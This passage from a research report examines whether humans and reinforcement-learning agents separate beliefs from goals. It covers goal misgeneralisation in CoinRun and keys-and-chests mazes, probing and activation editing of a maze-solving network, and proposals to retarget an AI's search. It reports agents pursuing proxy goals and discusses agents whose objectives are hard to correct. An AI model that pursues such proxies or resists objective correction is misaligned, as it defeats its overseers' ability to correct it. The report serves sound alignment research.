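People can pick up a new prior quickly. In another coin-catching experiment, they learned a shift in the coin's average location nearly as fast as a Bayesian model. In an experiment on reproducing durations, people's answers were biased towards the middle of the range within blocks of only 70 trials, for each of six distributions.

A prior that people learn in one task does not always carry over to another. In one experiment, people learned where targets tended to appear by estimating their positions, then made two-way choices in a perceptual comparison task. The prior that the experimenters inferred from these choices was consistently broader than expected, so it influenced people's judgments less.

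People therefore failed the comparison test described earlier. The mismatch could mean that they learned a response partly specific to the first task, or that they stored one accurate prior but used it too little in the second task. Either way, a tester who measured the prior in only one task would have missed the problem.

### New payoffs

In Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy's pointing task with the red penalty circle, people generally aimed close to where they would earn the most, given the scatter of their own movements. The conditions were favourable, since they had practised the movement and could see exactly where the penalty was.

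People did less well in an experiment where they timed a movement and there was a penalty for being early or for being late (Mamassian, 2015). The ten participants began by overestimating the interval and easily learned to correct this, but they remained overconfident. Mamassian suggests that they underestimated either how variable their own timing was, which is a false belief, or how large the penalty for an error was, which is a distorted objective. Either mistake would lead someone to leave too small a margin for error.

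People may also care about things the experimenter did not include in the payoffs. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026), in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, reanalysed published experiments to infer what costs people were minimising. The best-fitting cost functions were always asymmetrical, and most included the effort of moving. The cost function researchers usually assume, which grows with the square of the error, was not the best fit in any of the experiments. People's priors matched the true distributions well in most tasks. So a person who stops short of the best point may have accurate beliefs about the target and understand the payoffs, but prefer a smaller movement.

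Niehues and colleagues also found that data from several levels of perceptual uncertainty can separate priors from costs that include effort. This is consistent with the result that a better sensor never separates prior-cost metamers, because that result allows any cost function, while Niehues and colleagues compare particular families of them. For example, if effort depends only on the movement, a tester can rule out a metamer in which the same movement is more tiring when the target is on the left.

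### New rewards and new routes

In another experiment, 58 people played 20 games each in a version of the reward and corridor swaps. In each game they watched three-step sequences that ended in rewards, then rated which starting point they preferred. Next they watched the sequences from the second step onwards, after the experimenters had swapped either the final rewards or the links between the second and third steps. They then rated the starting points again. Both changes made the other starting point better by the same amount, so a planner should respond equally to both.

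People's preferences shifted more after a reward swap than after a link swap. Dividing the reported test statistics by the square root of 58 gives the size of each effect in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Reward swap against no change | 1.33 |
| Link swap against no change | 1.19 |
| Reward swap against link swap | 0.38 |

People responded strongly to both changes, and the difference between the two responses was much smaller than either response. Neither a cached-value agent nor a successor agent would have responded to the link swap. The experimenters could explain the pattern by averaging the ratings of a planner and a successor agent, though they note that other mixtures are possible, such as a successor agent that replays memories. People also took longer to answer after a link swap, as they would if the swap made them work out the consequences again.

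The new links were apparently no harder to learn than the new rewards, since participants did not reach the experimenters' criterion sooner for one than for the other. In a second experiment, participants chose their own route through the rooms of a castle and were again more sensitive to changed rewards than to changed routes.

A new objective is harder to meet when it requires a policy that a person has never used. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) studied a two-step task in which outcomes had several features and the reward for each feature changed. They compared people with a planner, a model-free learner and two algorithms designed to learn many tasks. Across three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, they found strong evidence that people reuse policies they have already learned.

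The algorithm that does this stores several old policies $\pi_i$. For each one it also stores $\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)$, the features it expects to encounter after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following that policy from then on. When it receives new reward weights $w$, it chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

Suppose someone in the hall has learned one route to room A, from a time when A held the largest reward, and another to room B. If A now holds 1 and B holds 10, they can take the old route to B without any practice. If the tester then puts 20 in the side room C, they still go to B because neither old route ends at C, whereas a planner would go to C. This person can take in a new objective at once, but can act on it only with policies they developed for earlier objectives.

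### Why the results disagree

Familiarity with the cue explains part of the pattern. In the earlier studies that Lin and colleagues review, people adapted immediately when the cue was visual contrast, which they had dealt with all their lives, or one they had already used in training. They adapted poorly to the unfamiliar dot clouds in the octopus game. Lin and colleagues link this to the hypothesis that people generalise well only within the range that evolution or their own experience has prepared them for. Their second experiment fits this, but familiarity is not enough for full transfer. In their first experiment, both the prior and the noise level were familiar, and people still made only about half the change they should have.

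The same observers can also look Bayesian or not depending on the kind of answer the experimenter asks for. In one experiment, people and monkeys judged whether an image had moved during an eye movement. When they gave a continuous judgment, they relied on prior expectations in the way Bayes' rule recommends. When they had to choose between categories, they still did so for uncertainty that came from their own eye movements, but did the opposite for noise in the image. People also often ignore prior probabilities in reasoning problems, but not in perceptual ones. A tester who compares a language model's answers to word problems with people's performance in a pointing task may mistake this difference between tasks for a difference between machines and people.

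More practice can make transfer either easier or harder. People need enough trials to learn a prior. In an earlier dot-cloud experiment that Kiryakova and colleagues describe, participants who had a single prior to learn and twice as many trials gradually moved closer to the best weights. But long practice on a fixed task also gives people time to store the finished response, as seems to happen with visuomotor rotation. When people fail to transfer, they may therefore not have learned the components if training was brief, or may no longer be using them if it was long.

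The experiments differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them can suggest a cause but not establish it. Lin and colleagues' comparison of separate and mixed training is more useful because it changes only one thing. A tester could do the same by running the metamer test on visuomotor rotation both early and late in practice. If a disturbance appeared early but not late, stored responses would be a much better explanation of the original result.

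### What people can be a benchmark for

People have passed some tests of whether they separate their objectives from their beliefs, but their transfer is often partial and depends on the task, so the claim that humans separate the two in general is too strong. Even a perfect score would support only the behavioural claim, since none of these experiments examined how the brain stores a prior or a cost. Averages also hide large differences between individuals. An average transfer score of 0.5 could mean that everyone makes half the right change, or that half the people transfer fully and the rest not at all.

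People can still provide a useful reference score for a particular task if they and the agent get the same training, announcement and feedback, because small differences in procedure had large effects on people. For example, an agent that is told two priors differ in spread should be compared with the participants in the octopus game who were also told this. People can also show whether a test is too hard to be diagnostic. If they do badly on a combination they have practised from the start, an agent's failure on it is poor evidence of entanglement.

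The pattern of successes and failures may be more informative than the total score. An agent that adapts to new rewards much better than to new transitions resembles people in that respect, even if it scores higher than they do on both. The tester can use this resemblance to choose which control agents to try next, but it does not show that the agent uses the same algorithm as people.

Human performance should not be the passing mark, however, because an agent can match it and still be unsafe to correct by changing its objective. The half-strength inspector described earlier has a transfer score of 0.5, about the same as Lin and colleagues' participants had with new combinations of prior and noise. It keeps silent parts until the cost of a missed fault is about five times the level at which it should start discarding them.

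## Testing agents trained by reinforcement learning

Nobody chose the structure of a network trained by reinforcement learning, unlike that of the control agents, so it has to be found by testing. Most published tests of such networks change the environment but not the reward. They can show whether an agent's beliefs adapt while its objective stays fixed, but not whether its objective can change while its beliefs stay fixed.

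### Simplified Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) compared people and trained agents on altered Atari games. They chose changes that should make a game no harder for a person, and made them by overwriting the game's memory while it ran. In Pong, for instance, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was moving towards the agent.

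The test covered six kinds of agent that play from screen images, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game at once and uses a more complex network. Each agent had practised the original game for 200 million frames, more than a month of continuous play, and learned nothing further during the test. The table gives typical scores before and after seven of the changes.

| Game and change | What changed | PPO | IMPALA |
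|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player coloured red | Appearance | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: player and ball coloured red | Appearance | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong: opponent freezes | How objects move | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | How objects move | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | Dangers, and some chances to score | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| MsPacman: different maze | Layout | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
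| BankHeist: two police cars give chase | Dangers and rewards | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |

About 130 people took part in the comparison, at least eight on each of 15 games. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 games. IMPALA lost more than half of its score above random play on 10 of the same 15 games, and the other agents generally lost more.

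People did slightly worse on the modified BankHeist and clearly worse on the modified MsPacman. The BankHeist change makes each robbery pay more but adds police cars that constantly chase the player, so the effect depends on how well someone can escape. In MsPacman, Blüml and colleagues suspect that players were tired or had learned a safe route that did not suit the new maze. People still lost less there than any agent did. Some changes helped the agents. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000.

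The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between people and agents in general. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and because the researchers expected people to cope. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered game, but the agents couldn't. A beginner also has more room to improve than an agent that already scores 99 out of 100 at Boxing. However, these differences don't explain why the Boxing agent loses all of its advantage when its character turns red.

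### Brittle perception or entangled goals

Recolouring a boxer changes only the likelihood, which is how the state produces an image. The rewards and the rules of the game stay the same. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive processed information about the objects on the screen. One agent received object masks, which mark where each object is, and its score fell only from 94 to 80 when the player turned red. Much of PPO's failure at Boxing is therefore a failure to recognise the player.

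The object-based agents generally coped well with colour changes, but their better perception did not stop them from losing much of their score on most changes to the gameplay. The most robust type, which uses decision trees over object properties, kept its losses below 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

In Pong, an agent can see everything relevant and still draw the wrong conclusion. The opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier experiments found that agents rely on the paddle's height when they return the ball. When the opponent freezes, its paddle's height becomes misleading. The agent may have exactly the right objective but still treat the paddle as evidence of where the ball is.

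Kangaroo is a more likely example of a problem with the agent's goals. The player is a mother kangaroo who must reach her joey and can earn points on the way by collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues remark that agents prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the joey. But punching monkeys earns points, so an agent that hunts them may be pursuing the reward it was trained on. Removing the monkeys removes one source of reward but leaves the fruit and the joey. A tester could start the agent one step from the joey with no monkeys nearby. If the agent took the step, its score of zero in the full game would look more like a navigation failure than indifference to the joey.

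Blüml and colleagues call these failures misalignment, meaning that the agent chooses the right actions for the wrong reasons. Those reasons can be false beliefs or rigid habits as well as wrong goals. Their experiments cannot show that goals and beliefs are entangled, because no variation changes the reward alone. The BankHeist variation changes both the reward and the police, so a failure there could come from either change. The results are strong evidence against the weaker claim that agents with very high scores have world models they can adapt to small changes.

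### Goal misgeneralisation

In other experiments, an agent keeps its skill in a changed environment but uses it to pursue something its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues called this *goal misgeneralisation* in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which became a standard reference. One of their environments is a maze of keys and locked chests, where the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses a key each time. There were twice as many chests as keys in training but twice as many keys as chests in the test, while the reward stayed the same. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

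Another example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated an experiment in which the tester moves the coin to the middle. The agent still reached the end but typically ignored the coin.

The agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, which doesn't show that the two are stored separately. A policy of "go right and avoid obstacles" would behave the same way without storing a goal anywhere. The experiment moves the coin and holds the reward fixed, so it tests which objective best describes the agent's behaviour, but not whether anyone could replace that objective without changing the agent's skills and beliefs.

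Even the description of the objective is uncertain, because a false belief could produce the same run. The coin was always at the end in training, so an agent that wanted the coin might give that location a prior probability of 1. By Bayes' rule, its posterior would stay at 1 whatever it saw, and it would run past a coin in plain view. A less extreme prior could have the same effect. If the agent gave the middle a prior of 0.001, and seeing a coin there multiplied the odds by 100, its posterior for the middle would still be only about 0.09.

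The tester could separate these explanations by letting the agent watch levels with the coin in different places, without giving it any reward. An agent that wants the coin should correct its belief about where the coin is and start going to it, while one that wants to reach the end should keep going to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) describes something similar. An agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) kept learning in levels with the coin moved, without information about rewards there, and it generalised correctly, going to the coin. But ACE uses a special algorithm, so its success does not establish what an ordinary agent believes. Researchers have also edited the network of a maze-solving agent to look for its goal.

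More varied training removes the failure in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. This result fits both explanations, because when the coin's position varies, the agent isn't rewarded just for reaching the end and can't be certain where the coin is.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts training levels by whether they distinguish the true goal from a proxy. In the keys-and-chests maze, the true goal rewards only chests, and the proxy rewards keys as well. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent with either goal collects 3 keys and opens 3 chests, though the proxy makes it collect keys somewhat too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that values only chests needs 3 keys, while one that also values keys makes long detours for the other 7.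 If training contains almost no levels like the second, the reward does little to favor one goal over the other.

### Agents that infer hidden states

An agent can learn to update its beliefs well without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. In *meta-training*, developers give an agent a memory and train it on many tasks drawn from a distribution, so that it has to work out from experience which task it faces. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which the agent chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They could calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour for all 14 tasks, and the trained agents' behaviour, averaged over ten training runs, was virtually indistinguishable from it.

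They also compared the agents' memories with the information that an optimal agent needs. For a bandit whose arms either pay or don't, that is the number of successes and failures on each arm. The method, called *state-machine simulation*, has three steps:

1. Give both agents the same history, and train a small network to translate the memory of one into the memory of the other.
2. Measure how far the translated memory is from the real one.
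3. Let the second agent act from the translated memory, and measure how much its outputs change.

The tester then repeats the procedure in the other direction, because a memory that recorded everything would also contain the counts. Such a memory would be easy to translate into the optimal agent's memory but hard to reconstruct from it. Mikulik and colleagues found that the trained and optimal agents could approximately simulate each other. But in several cases an untrained network's memory could be translated about as accurately as a trained one's, so comparing outputs is more informative.

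These tests used new tasks from the same distribution as training, without changing the reward, prior or likelihood. The results support the claim that an agent can compute something close to a posterior, but they don't show whether it can use that posterior for a new goal. The bandit tasks would be poorly suited to testing this, because a payout is both the agent's evidence about an arm and what it is trying to obtain. If a tester changed the goal by doubling one arm's payout, the agent's belief about that arm should change too.

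### Training beliefs on prediction

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained one part of an agent to form beliefs and, separately, another part to act. The first network learns to predict the next observation and reward, and passes a compact summary of what has happened so far to a second network, which chooses actions. The training signal for good actions does not reach the first network. They compared this agent with a standard one that has the same layers but learns everything from reward.

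On most tasks both agents earned nearly the best possible reward. The predictive agent's summary was closer to the Bayes-optimal belief, most clearly when translating from the optimal belief to the agent's own. Kuo and colleagues also tried training the first network on the signal for good actions in addition to prediction. This did not bring the summary closer to the optimal belief overall, so prediction seems to have been enough.

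The oracle bandit task shows why a good belief can matter for reward. One of ten arms pays 5 and the others pay 1, so a random choice earns 1.4 on average. An eleventh arm pays at most 1, but the size of its payout identifies the best arm. The optimal policy is to pull the eleventh arm first, at a small loss, and then collect 5 each time from the best arm. The predictive agent learned this policy, while the standard agent learned to pull the eleventh arm but did not consistently use the information.

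Kuo and colleagues changed the likelihood in a version of the Tiger task. The agent faces two doors, with a reward of 10 for opening the one with a treasure behind it and −100 for opening the one with a tiger. It can also listen for the tiger, which has a reward of −1, but the report it hears is sometimes wrong, and the tiger may move. They trained the agents with reports that were 70% accurate and tested them, without retraining, with reports that were 80% accurate. The rewards and the tiger's movements stayed the same. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, near the optimum, and the standard agent's was −25.56.

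If the tiger stayed still, the new accuracy would reduce the number of agreeing reports the agent needs before opening a door from three to two. Opening a door has a positive expected payoff only if the odds of finding the treasure there are better than 10 to 1. A report that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds by 7/3, so two agreeing reports give odds of 5.4 to 1 and three give 12.7 to 1. At 80% accuracy, two agreeing reports give odds of 16 to 1. An agent that still treated the reports as 70% accurate would listen one more time than necessary.

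The returns do not show that the predictive agent made this adjustment, because even an agent that kept its old policy would do better when more of the reports were right. The comparison should include a reference agent that ignores the change. The standard agent had also failed to reach the optimum at 70% report accuracy, the level it trained on, so its poor result at 80% may reflect incomplete learning rather than a failure to transfer.

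The experiment also did not change the objective. A tester could cut the penalty for meeting the tiger from 100 to 10, which lowers the break-even odds to 1 to 1, and check that the agent opens doors sooner while its belief about the tiger stays the same. This would be an interesting test of the predictive design, because the network that forms beliefs never learns which actions are good. But that network takes rewards as input and learns to predict them, so an unfamiliar reward could still disturb the beliefs.

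### Modular agents and macaques

*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024) tests whether an agent copes better with change when its architecture separates beliefs from actions. The agent performs a task that macaques had already learned. It uses a joystick to steer towards a target on the ground that disappears after 0.3 seconds. It has no landmarks, so it must estimate its position from its own joystick commands and a noisy view of its motion. It gets a reward only if it stops within 65 cm of the target.

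Each agent had an actor, which chooses movements, and a critic, which estimates their value during training. A holistic actor or critic used a single network with memory for everything. A modular one used a network with memory followed by one without, so only the first could combine evidence over time into a belief about position. Zhang and colleagues trained all four combinations of actor and critic from eight random starting points each.

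They then froze the weights and made the joystick 1.5 or 2 times as powerful. This changed the effects of the agent's actions but not the reward or the noise in its observations. An agent that repeated its old movements would travel up to twice as far as it should. The fully modular agent made the smallest errors, which were comparable to the monkeys'. Agents with a holistic critic did worse. The ranking was similar when random pushes moved the agent off course.

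A simplified calculation suggests why the modular agent did so well. In training, the noise in predicting speed from the joystick had a standard deviation of 0.2, as a fraction of maximum speed, and the noise in observing speed had a standard deviation of 0.1. The best weight on the observation is therefore

$$w=\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+0.1^2}=0.8$$

Suppose the joystick doubles in power but the agent still predicts a speed of 1. It observes a speed of 2, so it estimates $0.2\times1+0.8\times2=1.8$. Steering to a target 400 cm away, it would stop at about 444 cm, still inside the reward zone. An agent with the weights reversed would estimate a speed of 1.2 and stop at about 667 cm.

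An agent can therefore pass this test without learning that the joystick has changed. It only has to give more weight to what it sees than to what it predicts, which was the right policy for the noise it trained with. Zhang and colleagues found that the modular agent had learned roughly this weighting, and that it learned the opposite weighting when they swapped the noise levels in training. Agents with holistic critics tended to rely too much on the less reliable source.

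The modular agent seems to have adapted less well to a changed likelihood. When Zhang and colleagues raised the noise in the observations, its losses resembled those of a filter that kept its old weights. If the observation noise rises from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, the best weight falls from 0.8 to 0.31. The agent had apparently learned the right weights for one noise level but not how to recalculate them for another. Zhang and colleagues found other tasks in which the holistic agent's beliefs were more useful.

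The rewarded location was always the target, so these experiments don't show whether the modular agent could adopt a new goal. Its memory network forms the beliefs, but that network is trained using reward. The critic plays no part in choosing actions after training, so editing its values alone would not give the agent a new goal. One test of the objective would be to reward the agent for stopping one metre beyond the target, retrain only the second part of the actor, and measure whether the agent's estimates of its own position remained accurate.

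### What MuZero's model leaves out

An agent that plans with a learned model might seem sure to pass a test with new rewards, as the model-based planner did in the hall with two doors. It depends on what the model has learned to predict. MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, plans by searching through possible sequences of actions. Its model has three parts:

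$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (\mathbf p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far into an internal state. For each imagined action, $g$ gives the next internal state and the reward, and $f$ gives a value and action probabilities that guide the search. Training compares only the reward, value and action probabilities with real experience, so the internal state doesn't have to predict what the agent will see next.

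This makes the model efficient for one objective but potentially useless for another. Suppose the hall leads to two side rooms, C and D, and neither contains a reward. The model can represent both rooms by the same internal state without losing accuracy. If a tester then puts a reward of 20 in C, the agent needs to know which actions lead to C rather than D, and the model may never have stored that. The tester also couldn't just swap the reward function, because $g$ produces the reward together with the next state, and $f$ contains values and action probabilities learned for the old reward.

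In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found a related weakness by experiment. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They used each agent's model to predict the rewards that would follow from different sequences of actions. The predictions were accurate over short horizons for the agent's own policy, but the errors grew as the horizon lengthened and as the sequences became less likely under that policy.

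The model's errors limited planning. He and colleagues removed the learned action probabilities from the search, so the agent had to find good actions using the model alone. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. The action probabilities normally keep the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

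He and colleagues changed the policy under evaluation but kept the reward and the environment fixed, so we can only infer from their results that a model would fail under new rewards. That inference is plausible because a new objective often requires actions that the old policy rarely took. It also fits Beren's argument that learning from reward alone leaves out whatever the reward doesn't depend on. However, He and colleagues caution that their findings do not apply directly to agents with other training objectives. They suggest that learning to reconstruct observations might help a model generalise when data are scarce.

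### Differences from people

Few of these experiments tested people on the same task as the agents. The table separates differences that researchers have measured from those that are still conjecture.

| Possible difference | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents lose much of their score on simplified Atari games, while most people's scores rise | Measured | Blüml and colleagues tested both on 15 games, chosen partly because agents did badly on them |
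| Agents lose more than people in a new MsPacman maze | Measured | Blüml and colleagues; both groups did worse than in the original maze |
| Less modular navigation agents make larger errors when the joystick changes | Measured against macaques, not people | Zhang and colleagues |
| Agents mistake a proxy for the goal where people would not | Conjecture | The key and coin results above come from agents alone |
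| Agents update beliefs in a more Bayesian way than people | Conjecture | Mikulik and colleagues tested agents on familiar task distributions, while people's partial transfer comes from different tasks with changed components |
| MuZero adapts less well than people to a new reward | Conjecture | He and colleagues varied the policy, not the reward, and did not test people |
| Agents' goals are more entangled with their beliefs than people's | Conjecture | None of these experiments changed the reward alone and then measured the agent's beliefs |

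## Finding and editing beliefs and goals inside the network

An agent that runs past a coin may want something else or may not believe the coin is there, and its choices often fit both explanations. A tester with access to the network can look for the belief and the goal directly in its *activations*, the numbers it computes from an input on the way to an output. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, so anything the network has inferred about the current situation must be in the activations.

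### Editing one variable at a time

A tester can check the representational claim, that the posterior and the costs are separate internal variables, in six steps:

1. Train the agent on many combinations of prior, likelihood and cost, so that beliefs and goals vary independently.
2. Train a *probe*, a small model that reads a variable from the activations, to predict the posterior. Check it on situations it did not train on.
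3. Change only the costs and look for activations that change with them. Train a second probe to read the costs from these.
4. Overwrite the belief variable. The agent's choice should now fit the new belief and the old costs, and the cost readout should not move.
5. Restore the belief and overwrite the goal variable. The choice should now fit the old belief and the new costs, and the belief readout should not move.
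6. Make random edits of the same size, to check that the effects don't come from disturbing the network in general.

In the parts inspector, both kinds of edit can produce the same choice. After silence from the 80% sensor, the inspector should discard the part if the tester sets its posterior to 0.5, and also if the tester sets the cost of a missed fault to 20. The 95% sensor from the earlier transfer test separates the two edits:

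| Edit | 80% sensor silent | 95% sensor silent | Readout that should not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.67, keep | −3.23, keep | |
| Posterior set to 0.5 | 1.10, discard | 1.10, **discard** | Cost ratio, at 3 |
| Cost of a missed fault set to 20 | 0.22, discard | −1.34, **keep** | Posterior, at about 0.06 and 0.01 |

The first step matters because a probe can learn to read the decision score instead of the belief. If the costs are always 3 and 1, the inspector's decision score is always its log posterior odds plus 1.10, so a probe trained on that data might read the score and subtract 1.10. When the tester raises the cost from 3 to 20, the score rises by 1.90, and so does the probe's estimate of the belief. The tester would measure leakage of 100% in an inspector whose belief had not changed. An edit that merely rescales the activations can also distort the probe's output, making intact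 information look lost.

### When a readable variable goes unused

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a network with two groups of activations, where the first contains a model of the world but the later layers use only the second. A probe would find the model, but editing it would not change the network's output. Because a probe can combine thousands of activations, it can easily find some fact about the world that the network never uses.

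Li and his co-authors propose criteria that exclude such cases. The world is in some state $w$, and an observation function $\alpha$ turns it into the network's input. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the input into activations, and the second part, $f_2$, turns those into an output. Let $\varphi(w)$ be a simplified description of the world, such as the positions of the pieces on a board. The network contains a world model if a simple function $g$ can read that description from the activations:

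$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi(w)$$

The tester has to decide in advance what counts as simple, for instance only linear functions, because a powerful enough $g$ could work out the description by itself. Further conditions make the finding more interesting:

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the description from the raw input |
| Emergent | No equally simple function can read it from the output |
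| Causal | The description determines some aspect of the output, so editing it changes that aspect predictably |
| Causally complete | The description determines the whole output |
| Local | The model works only in some situations |

One example is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the review was positive or negative. When researchers fixed the neuron at 0, the network wrote negative text, and at 1 it wrote positive text. The neuron is therefore causal, but not causally complete, because a review's sentiment alone doesn't determine its next character.

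The two-row lookup table for the inspector shows why the first two conditions are needed. With the original fault rate and sensor, a linear probe can recover the posterior exactly from the alarm signal, because the posterior is about 0.06, plus 0.44 if the alarm sounds. The probe can also recover it from the output, because the table discards after every alarm and at no other time. The table's "world model" is therefore neither learned nor emergent. If the fault rate, the accuracy and the costs all vary, the posterior is no longer a linear function of the input, and a decision to discard could result from either a likely fault or an expensive one.

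In practice these equations hold only approximately, and Li and colleagues note that a network may combine a world model with rough heuristics. Their criteria cover the state of the world but not the effects of actions, and they don't define a goal. A tester could train a probe to read the costs, but only for an agent that has experienced different costs. If the agent's objective stayed the same throughout training, every example has the same label, so the probe can't learn to tell different costs apart.

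### The maze-solving network

The best-known attempt to find a goal inside a trained agent had to work around this problem. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a simulated mouse from the goal misgeneralisation experiments. The mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which in training was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

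The researchers first tested whether they could predict if the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. Even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, the mouse was more likely to pursue the cheese when it was closer to that square in a straight line.

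The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch and keep the results arranged as a grid. About halfway through, it has 128 of these grids, called channels, each with 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in total. The researchers viewed the channels as pictures and found eleven with high values wherever the cheese was.

To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activations in all eleven with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry something else, since some moves changed even when the location didn't.

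They then tried to steer the mouse by hand. Setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5 often made it walk towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure how well this worked for any target square, they took the direct path of $n$ steps from the start and averaged the probabilities $p_i$ of its steps geometrically:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

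In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the mouse's probability of staying on the path at each step, averaged over all squares, was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven edited. These per-step probabilities are not success rates. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 2.6% of the time, though it could still arrive after deviating.

The edits failed in several ways:

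- The mouse was harder to steer to squares far from the route between its starting corner and the top right.
- Steering worked less well in larger mazes.
- The mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.
- Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

### Whether the edits replaced a goal

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as goal representations. In this report's terms, however, the location of the cheese is part of the state of the world. A mouse that wants cheese but is deceived about the cheese's location would also walk to the wrong place. The edit may therefore have given the mouse a false belief without changing its objective.

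Another of the team's edits supports this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by taking the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. When they subtracted this vector as the mouse moved, its median probability of choosing the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes, and it mostly went towards the top right instead. Adding the vector had little effect, although it should have made the mouse more likely to go to the cheese if it represented wanting cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. Both results make sense if the vector means "there is cheese here".

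A tester could determine whether an internal marker represents the cheese's location or the place the mouse is trying to reach by training a mouse with two coloured borders, one signalling a reward for reaching the cheese and the other a reward for staying away from it. If the marker represents the cheese's location, moving it should attract the mouse to the new location under the first border and repel it under the second. If it represents the place the mouse is trying to reach, moving it should attract the mouse under both. The original mouse never had a reason to avoid cheese, so its network did not need to represent the two locations separately.

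The study shows that editing a network can change where an agent goes without retraining it or destroying its ability to walk through a maze. But the edits could only send the mouse towards places, and it had already learned to go to places, so the study doesn't show that editing can give it a new objective, such as finding the longest dead end.

### Retargeting the search

If an AI's goal were fully replaceable, its designers could "retarget the search", as John Wentworth proposed in 2022. Wentworth assumes that a capable AI contains a general search process, which takes a target and finds a way to reach it, and that the AI has an internal concept for whatever its designers want. If both are true, designers could use interpretability tools to find the search process and the concept, then make that concept the search's target. The AI's knowledge and problem-solving skills would stay the same.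 For the inspector, this would mean finding the part of the network that minimises expected cost and giving it the plant's actual costs.

The main objection is that a network may have no single place where its target is stored. Shard theory, which some of the maze researchers used to interpret their results, holds that training produces many separate drives, each active in particular contexts. The mouse fits this description, because when the researchers suppressed its attraction to cheese, it followed its other tendency, to go to the top right. Likewise, an engineer might correct the inspector's penalty for cracks without noticing that the inspector also discards any part that looks dark.

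A later experiment found no dedicated channels even when the agent had several targets. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* summarises a master's thesis about an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. Its network is smaller than the mouse's, with five convolutional layers. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. Linear probes on three of the layers still identified the current target with 97% to 99% accuracy.

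In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent could go straight to any object, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. According to the thesis, this happens because activations normally rise as the agent collects things, so raising them all imitates a later stage of the game. If so, the edit also changed something closer to a belief about how much of the task was already done. The explanation is incomplete, because lowering the activations by 5.8 made the agent take the red key first 52% of the time, and the author is unsure why.

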